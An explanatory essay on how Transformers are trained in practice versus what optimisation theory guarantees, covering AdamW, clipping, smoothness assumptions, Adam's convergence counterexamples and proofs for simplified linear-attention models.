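# The gap between Transformer training practice and optimisation theory

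## How a Transformer is trained and what a theory of it should explain

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often text split into short pieces, and predicts which piece comes next. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and almost all large language models use it. To train one, engineers start with random values for its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and change them step by step until the predictions fit a large collection of text. The training recipe is the full set of choices for a training run: the optimiser (the rule that changes the weights), learning-rate schedule, batch size, weight decay, clipping, initialisation and normalisation.

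Optimisation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such rules, and in particular when a procedure for lowering the value of a function succeeds and how fast. It is much older than neural networks. Cauchy published the first paper on gradient descent in 1847. Even so, engineers found the recipes for Transformers mostly by trial and error. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), calls the theoretical understanding of large language models "disproportionately nascent" compared with the engineering. It attributes this to the scale of the models and to behaviours that do not appear in smaller ones.

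In *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, the optimisation researcher Mark Schmidt (2026) describes the same gap using a distinction between two cultures drawn by the late Dimitri Bertsekas. One culture treats convergence analysis as mathematics and values general results with elegant proofs. The other holds that algorithms must be tested experimentally anyway, so proofs add little. Schmidt writes that the two cultures seemed to be coming together around 2015 but have since moved far apart.

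### The network and its loss

A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents the token at position i by a vector xᵢ and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model of the same name in detail. The smaller version of that model has 7 billion weights, 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

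The attention layer multiplies each xᵢ by three learned matrices to obtain a query Qxᵢ, a key Kxᵢ and a value Vxᵢ. The query at position i and the key at position j together give a score,

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √dₖ,

where dₖ is the length of the key vector. These scores are the attention logits. The softmax function turns the scores for position i and all earlier positions into positive weights that add up to one:

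aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ), with r running from 1 to i.

The layer then computes the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ. The exponential turns modest differences between scores into large differences between weights, so a score that exceeds another by 5 receives about 148 times the weight. In practice, a layer has many attention heads that each run this computation in parallel (32 in each layer of the smaller Olmo 3), and another matrix combines their outputs.

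The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate vector is usually longer than the original. In the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, it has 11,008 entries.

Neither layer replaces its input. A residual connection adds the layer's output to what went in, so that in a common arrangement a block computes

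h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = h + FeedForward(Norm(h)).

Norm stands for normalisation. The usual variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, so the layer's input has a standard size however large x has grown. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, instead normalise each layer's output, as in x + Norm(Attention(x)), and Olmo 3 does the same.

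After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The training objective is the next-token cross-entropy loss. For a text with tokens z₁, z₂, and so on, and with θ standing for all the weights, the loss f(θ) is the average over positions t of

−log p(zₜ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₜ; θ).

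A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 at that position. The loss is 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred, and 11.5 if the model gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000. The average loss cannot reach zero on ordinary text, because a sentence can often continue in more than one way.

### Gradient, curvature and noise

The gradient ∇f(θ) lists the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A small move against the gradient lowers the loss more than an equally small move in any other direction. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move at each step.

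How far the weights can safely move depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers never write it out and instead estimate its properties from its products with vectors. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in the space of weights, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction at the current weights.

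A quadratic loss shows why this number matters. Along a direction with curvature c, the loss is ½cw², its gradient is cw, and a step of gradient descent replaces w by (1 − ηc)w. The distance from the minimum shrinks only if η is below 2/c. Schmidt gives an example with curvatures from 100 down to 1. At η = 0.019, just under the limit of 0.02 for the steepest direction, the steep coordinate crosses the minimum and shrinks by 10% at every step. The flat coordinate shrinks by only 1.9% per step and still has 15% of its starting value after 100 steps. At η = 0.021, the steep coordinate grows by 10% per step and the run diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. In a Transformer, the curvature also changes as the weights move, so this limit changes during training.

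Calculating the gradient over the whole training set would take far too much compute, so engineers use the average gradient g on a batch, a random sample of the data. Gradient noise is the random difference between g and the true gradient ∇f(θ), and its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Schmidt separates training into two phases by comparing the true gradient with this noise. Early on, the true gradient is larger than the noise, and training behaves much like gradient descent on all the data. Later, the gradient shrinks, but the noise need not shrink with it. In language modelling the noise does not vanish, because no setting of the weights fits every next token perfectly. Progress in this later phase depends on limiting the effect of noise, and a technique that helps in one phase can hurt in the other.

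### The SGD and AdamW updates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps against the batch gradient. In the usual form with momentum it keeps a decaying sum m of past gradients, governed by a number μ that is often 0.9:

mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜmₜ.

Every weight shares the same learning rate. The subscript on η allows for a schedule, which changes the learning rate over the run.

Adam gives each weight its own step size, which it computes from two running averages. One average tracks the gradient and the other tracks its square. AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, as a separate term. With all operations applying entry by entry, the update is

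mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ [ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) + λθₜ ].

Dividing by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ corrects for the averages starting at zero. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the decay. Most recipes also clip the gradient first, which means rescaling it to a threshold length, usually 1, if its length ‖g‖ exceeds that threshold.

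Suppose two weights both equal 0.5 and their gradients after clipping are 0.1 and 0.0001, a thousandfold difference. The table shows the first AdamW step for each weight, with η = 0.0002, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁸ and λ = 0.1.

| Quantity | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| m = 0.1g | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| v = 0.05g² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| m̂ = m / 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
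| √v̂ = √(v / 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| Decay term λθ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Decrease in the weight | 0.00021 | 0.00021 |
| New weight | 0.49979 | 0.49979 |
| Decrease under SGD at the same η, without decay | 0.00002 | 0.00000002 |

The gradient's size cancels, so both weights move by the same amount. SGD would have moved weight A a thousand times as far as weight B. On this first step, Adam is almost exactly sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The two methods differ once a weight's gradient changes from step to step. If both gradients reverse sign at the second step, m̂ falls to about 5% of the gradient's size while √v̂ stays the same, so the gradient part of the update shrinks to about 5% of η. Adam thus takes full steps when successive gradients agree and short ones when they conflict. Whether this explains Adam's advantage over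 SGD on Transformers is disputed.

Even ε has a visible effect. For a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁶, the ratio in the first step is 0.99 if ε is 10⁻⁸ but only 0.09 if ε is 10⁻⁵, a default in some training software. When Walsh and colleagues reduced ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, the loss fell faster early in training and the gradient norm settled sooner, at a lower level.

### A documented recipe

Leading commercial laboratories often keep their training recipes secret, so the best records come from open releases. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) is the release post for a 3-billion-weight model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, using 384 Nvidia H100 processors for 24 days. A much longer companion text, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), explains the reasoning behind the settings.

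A setting can be justified in three ways. A derivation obtains the value from a mathematical argument. In an ablation, engineers change one thing, train again, usually on a smaller scale, and keep whichever version did better. Custom means keeping a value because earlier models used it.

| Setting | Value in SmolLM3 | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | Ablation against two newer optimisers, Muon and AdEMAMix; chosen for stability |
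| β₁ and β₂ | 0.9 and 0.95 | Custom |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | Custom |
| Weight decay on token embeddings | None | Custom, following Walsh and colleagues, then ablation |
| Gradient clipping | Length 1 | Custom |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0002 | Ablation: a sweep over several values |
| Schedule | Warmup-stable-decay, falling linearly to zero over the last 10% of steps | Ablation against cosine decay; equal results, chosen for flexibility |
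| Warmup | 2,000 steps | Custom |
| Batch size | 2.36 million tokens | Ablation from 2 to 4 million; little difference, so chosen for hardware speed |

None of the entries in the table was derived from theory. Hugging Face calls the optimiser settings "a very vanilla setting" and describes machine learning as an experimental science.

Some of the ablations give stronger evidence than others. In runs on 100 billion tokens with a 1-billion-weight model, both Muon and AdEMAMix reached a lower loss than AdamW. Hugging Face rejected them because they diverged more often at 3 billion weights, and it suspects but has not confirmed that a software bug was partly responsible. The learning-rate sweep also used 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final run. A rate of 0.0002 did much better than 0.0001, and 0.0003 did very slightly better than 0.0002, but the team chose 0.0002 because it feared instability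 later on.

Short learning-rate sweeps can mislead. When Walsh and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.0003 and 0.0006 on OLMo 2, the higher rate did better at first, and the lower one did better only well after 200 billion tokens. But once they decayed the learning rate to zero, the variants finished with nearly the same loss. This suggests that a broad range of learning rates is acceptable and that a sweep does not need to find the exact optimum.

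The table omits two parts of the recipe, initialisation and normalisation, which are documented more fully for the Olmo family. Walsh and colleagues draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. They chose this scheme by ablation, in a test set-up they had deliberately made unstable by shortening the warmup. Their score for the share of steps with extreme jumps in the gradient norm fell from 0.40 to 0.03. After choosing the scheme by experiment, they checked it against a theoretical condition for carrying settings from narrow models to wide ones, which it fitted better than the old scheme did. Their normalisation scheme, which also normalises queries and keys, came from ablation as well, and neither of its two changes worked well without the other.

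Custom is clearest in the settings that stay the same from paper to paper. *MoLS* (2026), a study of separate learning rates for different parts of a model, takes β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 from "common LLM training settings". *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and *DepthBench* (2026), which compares designs for residual connections, use the same two values, with weight decay of 0.1 and clipping at 1. This agreement is weaker evidence for the values than it looks, because the teams are largely copying shared defaults and few of them search for alternatives. The agreement doesn't extend to warmup, which lasts 100 steps for Index SLM, 2,000 for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, and a tenth of the whole run in *MoLS* and *DepthBench*. SmolLM3 trains for roughly 4.7 million steps, so its warmup takes up 0.04% of training.

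### Four things a theory can deliver

"Theory" can mean a guarantee, an explanation, a prediction or a prescription, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

A guarantee is a theorem that training converges if certain assumptions hold. The standard example assumes a smoothness constant L, an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change anywhere. Gradient descent on the full data with a constant learning rate below 2/L then lowers the loss at every step, and if the loss is bounded below, the gradient tends to zero. The theorem doesn't determine how low the loss will get, and it applies only if L is finite. Schmidt treats L as infinite for neural networks. He adds that most such theorems bound the progress of a single step by assuming the worst curvature anywhere, whereas practitioners tune the learning rate for the final result.

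An explanation identifies the property of the problem that makes a method work, and it should be clearly wrong if that property is absent. One candidate explanation for gradient clipping is that sharpness tends to be high where the gradient is large. Only short steps would then be safe in those regions, and clipping shortens the steps there. Researchers can test this by measuring whether sharpness and gradient size rise together in Transformers. The explanation does not by itself give the threshold of 1 in the table.

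A prediction is a number that someone can compute before a measurement and then compare with the result. For the quadratic loss above, the prediction is 2/c, the learning rate at which oscillations start to grow. For a Transformer, predictions would include the learning rate at which a run diverges and the loss it reaches after a given number of tokens.

A prescription is a rule for choosing a setting from known facts about a run. The convergence theorem suggests η = 1/L, which gives the best bound on progress, but Schmidt reports that this choice works "terribly in practice". If L is infinite, η would be zero and the parameters would never change. Other prescriptions come from simple arguments about noise. The variance of an update is proportional to η² divided by the batch size, so multiplying η by √k keeps the variance constant when the batch becomes k times larger. Hugging Face recommends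 this as a rule of thumb for AdamW.

Olmo 3 departs from the square-root rule, under which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size. Ettinger and colleagues used a batch twice as large for their 32-billion-weight model as for their 7-billion-weight one, and they also doubled the peak learning rate, from 0.0003 to 0.0006. The rule would have given about 0.00042, without any allowance for the larger model. They call the higher rate unintuitive and note that the larger batch only partly compensates for it.

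A prescription can also be useful without an explanation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models at a range of computing budgets, recorded which learning rates and batch sizes gave close to the best loss, and fitted power-law curves that extend to larger budgets. Hugging Face presents these curves as useful starting points, but they summarise experiments and don't explain why the exponents have the values they do.

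The central question about the gap between practice and theory is whether each line of the recipe has a guarantee, an explanation, a prediction or a prescription. For the 2,000 warmup steps, a guarantee would be a theorem that training with warmup converges under conditions that hold for real Transformers. An explanation would identify what goes wrong without warmup. A prediction would give the largest learning rate that a run tolerates at, say, its hundredth step. A prescription would derive the number 2,000, or a better one, from the model's dimensions, its initialisation and the batch size. Hugging Face took the number from common practice, and has found that a longer warmup generally makes no difference in long runs.

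## Convergence theorems and the assumptions Transformers break

Most convergence theorems for gradient descent rely on the descent lemma, an inequality that gives a limit on the learning rate in terms of the smoothness constant L.

### The descent lemma

Suppose the curvature of the loss is at most L everywhere and in every direction. Between two settings of the weights, θ and θ′, the loss starts out along its slope at θ, and curvature can add at most L/2 times the squared distance:

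f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f(θ) · (θ′ − θ) + (L/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

A step of gradient descent sets θ′ = θ − η∇f(θ), which turns the bound into

f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(θ)‖².

The bracket is positive whenever η is below 2/L, which is why the standard theorem has that limit. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(θ)‖²/(2L).

For SGD without momentum, let σ² be the average squared length of the gradient noise g − ∇f. The noise averages to zero, so the average of ‖g‖² is ‖∇f‖² + σ², and the expected loss after a step satisfies

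E f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(θ)‖² + (η²L/2)σ².

Schmidt rearranges this into a limit on the learning rate. The expected loss falls if

η < (2/L) · 1 / (1 + σ²/‖∇f(θ)‖²).

This accounts for the two phases of training. In the gradient-dominated phase, the limit on the learning rate is close to 2/L. In the noise-dominated phase, the limit keeps falling, reaching 0.02/L when σ² is 99 times ‖∇f‖², and a run with a constant learning rate starts to wander. At η = 1/L, the bound guarantees progress until ‖∇f‖² has fallen to σ². At a tenth of that rate, it guarantees progress until ‖∇f‖² is about 5% of σ², but the guaranteed drop per step in the early phase is about a fifth as large.

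A larger batch reduces σ² and so lengthens the first phase. Deep in the second phase, the limit on η is proportional to the batch size. This gives a linear scaling rule, in which the learning rate doubles when the batch size doubles, up to the cap of 2/L. The square-root rule instead keeps the variance of the update constant.

### What the theorems guarantee

Without noise, the total drop in loss over T steps at η = 1/L cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The smallest squared gradient norm over those steps is therefore at most 2LΔ/T, so gradient descent needs at most 2LΔ/ε² steps to reach a gradient norm of ε. With noise, the number of steps grows in proportion to ΔLσ²/ε⁴, so reaching a gradient norm ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps.

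A small gradient does not imply a low loss, because the gradient also vanishes at saddle points and poor local minima. Theorists accept a small gradient as the target because better targets are too hard to guarantee. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that finding even an approximate global minimum of a general non-convex function is intractable, as is testing whether a given point is a local minimum.

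The guarantee also applies only to the smallest or average gradient over the run, whereas engineers usually keep the final weights. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) shows that for any point chosen by a fixed rule, such as the last one, there is no useful worst-case bound on the gradient that is independent of the number of weights.

### Why L is infinite for a Transformer

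All of this assumes that L is finite. An attention logit multiplies a query by a key, and each of these contains learned weights, so the loss depends on products of weights. The smallest example has one weight for each and a target of 1:

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Its Hessian has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the other two places.

| a | b | Loss | Gradient length | Sharpness | Safe step, 2/sharpness |
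|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 4,900.5 | 1,400 | 299 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

When a and b both equal t, with t at least 1, the sharpness is 3t² − 1, which grows without limit as t increases, so no finite L bounds it over the whole space. A learning rate of 0.5 is safe near a = b = 1, but from a = b = 10 it sends both weights to −485 in one step and raises the loss to about 28 billion. Staying within the safe step size is sufficient for the loss to fall, but not necessary. From a = b = 10, a learning rate of 0.01 exceeds the safe step size but still happens to reach a = b = 0.1, where the loss is 0.49, because the curvature falls along the step.

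Cross-entropy has the same problem. For the loss log(1 + exp(−ab)), the curvature in b at b = 0 is a²/4, which is unbounded in a.

Depth makes the growth faster. For feedforward networks with n layers, Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, bound the change in the model's gradient by the distance moved times a polynomial of degree 2n − 2 in the size of the weights. From this they derive the first convergence guarantee for such networks that holds for any width, depth, initialisation and dataset. The learning rate has to shrink as the weights or the loss grow, and the bound on the smallest squared gradient after T steps falls only as 1/T^(1/n). Halving that bound takes four times as many steps with two layers and about four billion times as many with 32. Extra layers also slowed convergence in their image-classification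 experiments, so the dependence on depth may be real. The theorem covers neither attention nor gradient noise.

A second difficulty is that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs are unbounded, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. This means there is no constant K such that changing the input by a given amount always changes the output by at most K times that amount.

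The argument is easiest to follow when the tokens are single numbers. Suppose the scores are sᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ and the values are the tokens themselves. If xᵢ = 0, all of token i's scores are zero, so it attends equally to every token. A small change in xᵢ shifts its attention towards the larger or smaller tokens, and its output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus 1/N, where N is the number of tokens. That rate is 1 for the tokens 0, 1 and −1, and about 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100.

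This result is less of a problem for real models because normalisation keeps the inputs of an attention layer to a standard size, and Kim and colleagues note that bounded inputs restore Lipschitz continuity. The Lipschitz constant still depends on that size, and according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds also grow with the length of the sequence. The two-weight problem also remains, since normalising the inputs does not stop the query and key matrices from growing.

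The prescription η = 1/L is still impractical, even though weights stay finite in any actual run and L is finite over any bounded region. The bound for a large region can be enormous, nobody knows in advance which region a run will visit, and the sharpness along the way depends on the learning rate. Proofs about actual Transformers avoid the problem by restricting the model or the data.

### Smoothness that grows with the gradient

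One repair is to let the curvature bound vary from place to place. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, proposed the condition

‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(θ)‖,

where ‖∇²f(θ)‖ is the largest curvature in absolute value. The curvature may be arbitrarily large, provided the gradient is large there too.

If L₀ = L₁ = 1 and the gradient starts with length 1,000, the local limit on the learning rate without clipping, 2/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖), starts at about 0.002. By the time the gradient's length has fallen to 1, the limit has risen to 1, so a constant learning rate chosen for the start is about 500 times smaller than it needs to be.

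Clipping the gradient to length 1 limits each step to length η. While clipping is active, the slope lowers the loss by η‖∇f‖ and the curvature adds at most about (η²/2)(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖). Both terms now grow linearly with the gradient's size, so whether a step helps no longer depends on that size. In this example, η = 0.1 is safe at both the start and the end.

Zhang, He and colleagues used this to compare running times. Clipped gradient descent needs at most a number of steps proportional to L₀Δ/ε², plus a term that does not depend on ε. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate needs at least about L₁MΔ/(ε² log M) steps, where M is the largest gradient at any point with a loss no higher than the starting loss. Clipping can therefore be faster by an arbitrarily large factor if the starting point is bad enough. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀,L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) extends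 the analysis to noisy gradients on convex losses, where L₁ again contributes only an additive term.

Zhang, He and colleagues based the condition on measurements of a recurrent language model, an older design than the Transformer, in which estimated curvature and gradient length rose and fell together. They did not find this correlation in an image classifier trained with its usual recipe, which is consistent with clipping being standard for language models and less common for image models. But the correlation appeared in the image classifier when they trained it with clipping and a large learning rate, and it weakened in the language model when they trained without clipping, so it depends partly on how the model is trained.

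Later work has found the condition too strong. In the last two rows of the table, the gradient is zero while the sharpness is 100 or 10,000, and the sharpness grows without bound further along the same curve, so no choice of L₀ and L₁ can satisfy the condition. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) shows that the condition fails for simple two-layer networks even when the layers are kept in balance or a penalty discourages large weights. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) gives examples of small feedforward and recurrent networks that violate the condition even if the gradient is raised to any power below two.

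Both papers replace the gradient in the bound with the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Alimisis and colleagues prove this new bound for a model with a single attention layer. They also find that, in Transformers with 70 to 410 million weights, estimated curvature fell roughly in line with the loss for much of early training. The new bound still needs limits on the weights, because the loss gap is also zero in those two rows.

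Clipping has another justification that does not depend on curvature. If a few batches produce extremely large gradients, σ² can be infinite and the noisy descent bound is useless. Clipping at length τ replaces σ² with at most τ², but it introduces a bias, so the average clipped gradient no longer points exactly along ∇f. Schmidt notes that the run then converges only to a region around the solution.

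Neither argument accounts for the clipping in SmolLM3's recipe. In the theorem for noiseless gradients, the clipping threshold is the smaller of 10L₀ and L₀/L₁, and nobody knows these constants for a Transformer before training it. Both arguments also concern plain gradient steps, whereas the recipe clips gradients before passing them to AdamW. If clipping shrank every gradient by the same factor, AdamW would cancel it almost entirely. Its effect on AdamW must therefore come from shrinking some batches' gradients more than others, which reduces the weight of unusually large gradients in the running averages.

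### Does Adam converge?

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a convergence proof. They worked in the online setting, where each step t brings a new loss function fₜ, such as the loss on the next batch. The regret after T steps is the optimiser's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. Convergence here means the average regret per step tends to zero.

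Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in Adam's original convergence proof. The proof assumed that the effective step size, η/√v, never increases. This is true of SGD with a decreasing learning rate, which doesn't use v. But Adam's v is a running average of squared gradients, so when smaller gradients follow a large one, v falls and the effective step size can grow.

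They also showed that the claim itself is false. Their example has one weight x, restricted to values from −1 to 1, and linear losses whose slopes repeat in the pattern C, −1, −1, with C above 2. The slopes in a cycle add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best choice is x = −1. The table follows one cycle with C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, after v has settled into its repeating pattern.

| Slope | √v | Move under Adam, in units of η | Move under SGD, in units of η |
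|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68 | −1 |

SGD moves towards −1. Adam shrinks the one informative gradient to about the size of the other two, which push in the opposite direction, so it drifts to x = 1, the worst point available. Reddi and colleagues proved that a similar example exists for every β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂. SmolLM3's recipe uses 0.9 and 0.95, which satisfy this condition.

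Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far, so the effective step cannot grow. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found and repaired an error in AMSGrad's convergence proof too, but engineers mostly kept using Adam.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) generalises the counterexample to every β₁ and β₂ below 1, with slopes no larger than 3, and extends the failure to AdamW and Muon. At practical settings, however, the effect in its example is small. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and with ε negligible, the paper's formulas give a drift in the wrong direction only if the large slope lies between 2 and about 2.003. The three slopes then almost cancel, and the loss per step at the worst point is less than 0.002 higher than at the best.

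Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* how Adam can work despite these results. Reddi and colleagues choose the problem in their counterexample after fixing β₁ and β₂, whereas an engineer starts with a fixed problem and chooses β₁ and β₂ to suit it. When the problem is fixed first, unmodified Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, but it can diverge if β₂ is too small. When the noise does not vanish at the solution, as in language modelling, Adam reaches only a neighbourhood of the points with zero gradient, and the neighbourhood shrinks as β₂ approaches 1.

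The theorem's qualitative advice agrees well with experiment. Its threshold for β₂ rises as batches get smaller, and Zhang, Li and colleagues cite experiments on a 1.2-billion-weight language model in which the best β₂ was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2,048 and above. But the threshold itself is far from the values used in practice. The proof requires 1 − β₂ to be of order 1/n⁵, where n is the number of batches in the dataset. For a million batches that is 10⁻³⁰, whereas the usual recipe sets 1 − β₂ to 0.05. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not claim that the fifth power is necessary.

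Some other recent proofs assume that gradients stay bounded, and so assume away the divergence they are meant to rule out. Others give a bound on the number of steps that is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator. At the usual value of ε, this factor is 10⁸. The proof by Zhang, Li and colleagues avoids both problems, but it assumes a finite L for the loss on every batch, which the two-weight example violates.

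### Why worst-case bounds cannot favour Adam

A convergence proof for Adam that assumes only smoothness and bounded gradient noise would not explain its advantage over SGD. Arjevani and colleagues study algorithms that learn about the loss only through its values and noisy gradients. They prove that on the hardest losses with smoothness constant L, gradient noise variance at most σ² and a starting value at most Δ above the infimum, any such algorithm needs at least a constant times ΔLσ²/ε⁴ gradients to reach a gradient of length ε. SGD matches this bound up to a constant factor. Adam also relies only on noisy gradients, so no theorem can show that it has a better rate for this class of losses.

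The proof builds a loss on which an algorithm must discover about ΔL/ε² relevant coordinates in order, and each gradient reveals at most one new one. Noise hides the next coordinate most of the time, revealing it with a probability of about ε²/σ². Multiplying the number of coordinates by the average wait for each gives the bound. Rescaling coordinates does not help on this loss, because the algorithm has no information about the one it needs next.

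Nothing suggests that language modelling produces losses of this kind. A proof that Adam is better must assume a property that Transformer losses have and the chain lacks, then show that Adam benefits from it.

A narrower class does change the ranking, but in favour of variance-reduction methods, which reuse earlier gradients to cancel noise. If the gradient on each batch also varies smoothly with the weights, in an average sense, these methods need only about 1/ε³ gradients rather than 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.01, the two powers differ by a factor of 100. Yet Adam became the default, while variance reduction has had limited use in deep learning, as Zhang, He and colleagues observe.

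### Schmidt's four levels

Schmidt sorts theories of the learning rate by how much they take into account.

| Level | What determines the learning rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worst curvature anywhere, L, and the progress of a single step | η = 1/L |
| 2 | The curvature at the current weights, or a planned sequence of steps under a global L | Warmup |
| 3 | The current curvature in the direction of the step | Choosing the step that lowers the loss most |
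| 4 | The loss at the end of the run | Warmup-stable-decay; trying many settings and keeping the best |

He places most theory at level 1, some at level 2, and practice at level 4. The basic descent lemma belongs to level 1, while gradient-dependent smoothness belongs to level 2 because it replaces the global L with a local bound.

The levels can lead to opposite choices of step size even on a simple quadratic. Take a loss with curvatures 100 and 1, so L = 100, and start both coordinates at 1. After 25 steps at η = 1/L, the steep coordinate is zero and the flat one is 0.78. Schmidt suggests an alternative that breaks the level 1 rule by taking 24 steps at 2.1/L, then one at 1/L. During those 24 steps, the steep coordinate grows almost tenfold and the loss climbs from about 50 to about 4,850. The last step brings the steep coordinate to zero and the flat one to 0.59, so the final loss is about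 40% lower than with 1/L throughout. An engineer who compares only final losses would choose the second schedule, although 24 of its 25 steps exceed the descent lemma's limit.

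## Proofs that gradient descent trains small Transformers

The theorems in the last section cover broad classes of losses, most of which exclude Transformers. Other researchers start from the Transformer and simplify the model and the data until they can follow the weights throughout training and prove where they end up.

### One linear-attention layer, step by step

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each prompt holds N solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved example. To make a prompt, they draw a hidden vector w from a standard normal distribution and the inputs x₁, …, x_N and x_q from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ. They label each solved example with yᵢ = w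 · xᵢ, and the model has to predict w · x_q for the unsolved one. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the model has to learn a procedure for estimating it rather than memorise it.

The model is a single attention layer without the softmax, so the scores, divided by N, are used directly as weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett merge the key and query matrices into one matrix, because the two affect the output only through their product, and they merge the value and output matrices in the same way. The loss is the squared error averaged over all possible prompts, which removes gradient noise. Training follows gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇f(θ), the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero.

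With one-dimensional inputs, the calculation takes only a few lines. Let λ be the variance of the inputs. Two weights matter: a, from the merged key-query matrix, and b, from the merged value matrix. The others start at zero and stay there. Example i has the score a·xᵢ·x_q and the value b·yᵢ, so the prediction is

ŷ = ab · x_q · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Averaging the squared error over all prompts gives

f(a, b) = ½λ²Γ(ab − 1/Γ)² + constant, where Γ = λ(1 + 2/N).

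Apart from the constants, this is the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² from the last section, for which no single learning rate is safe everywhere. Gradient flow avoids the problem because its steps are infinitely small. It changes the weights according to

da/dt = λ²b(1 − Γab)

db/dt = λ²a(1 − Γab).

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes the right-hand sides equal, so a² − b² never changes. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett start both weights at the same small value σ. The weights then stay equal, and their product p = ab follows

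dp/dt = 2λ²p(1 − Γp).

This is the equation for logistic growth, so p grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at 1/Γ. For λ = 1, N = 20 and σ = 0.1, the product starts at 0.01 and ends at 0.909. It reaches 8% of its final value after 1 unit of time, 50% after 2.2 and 95% after 3.7. The loss falls from 0.49 to 0.045, the lowest value this model can reach.

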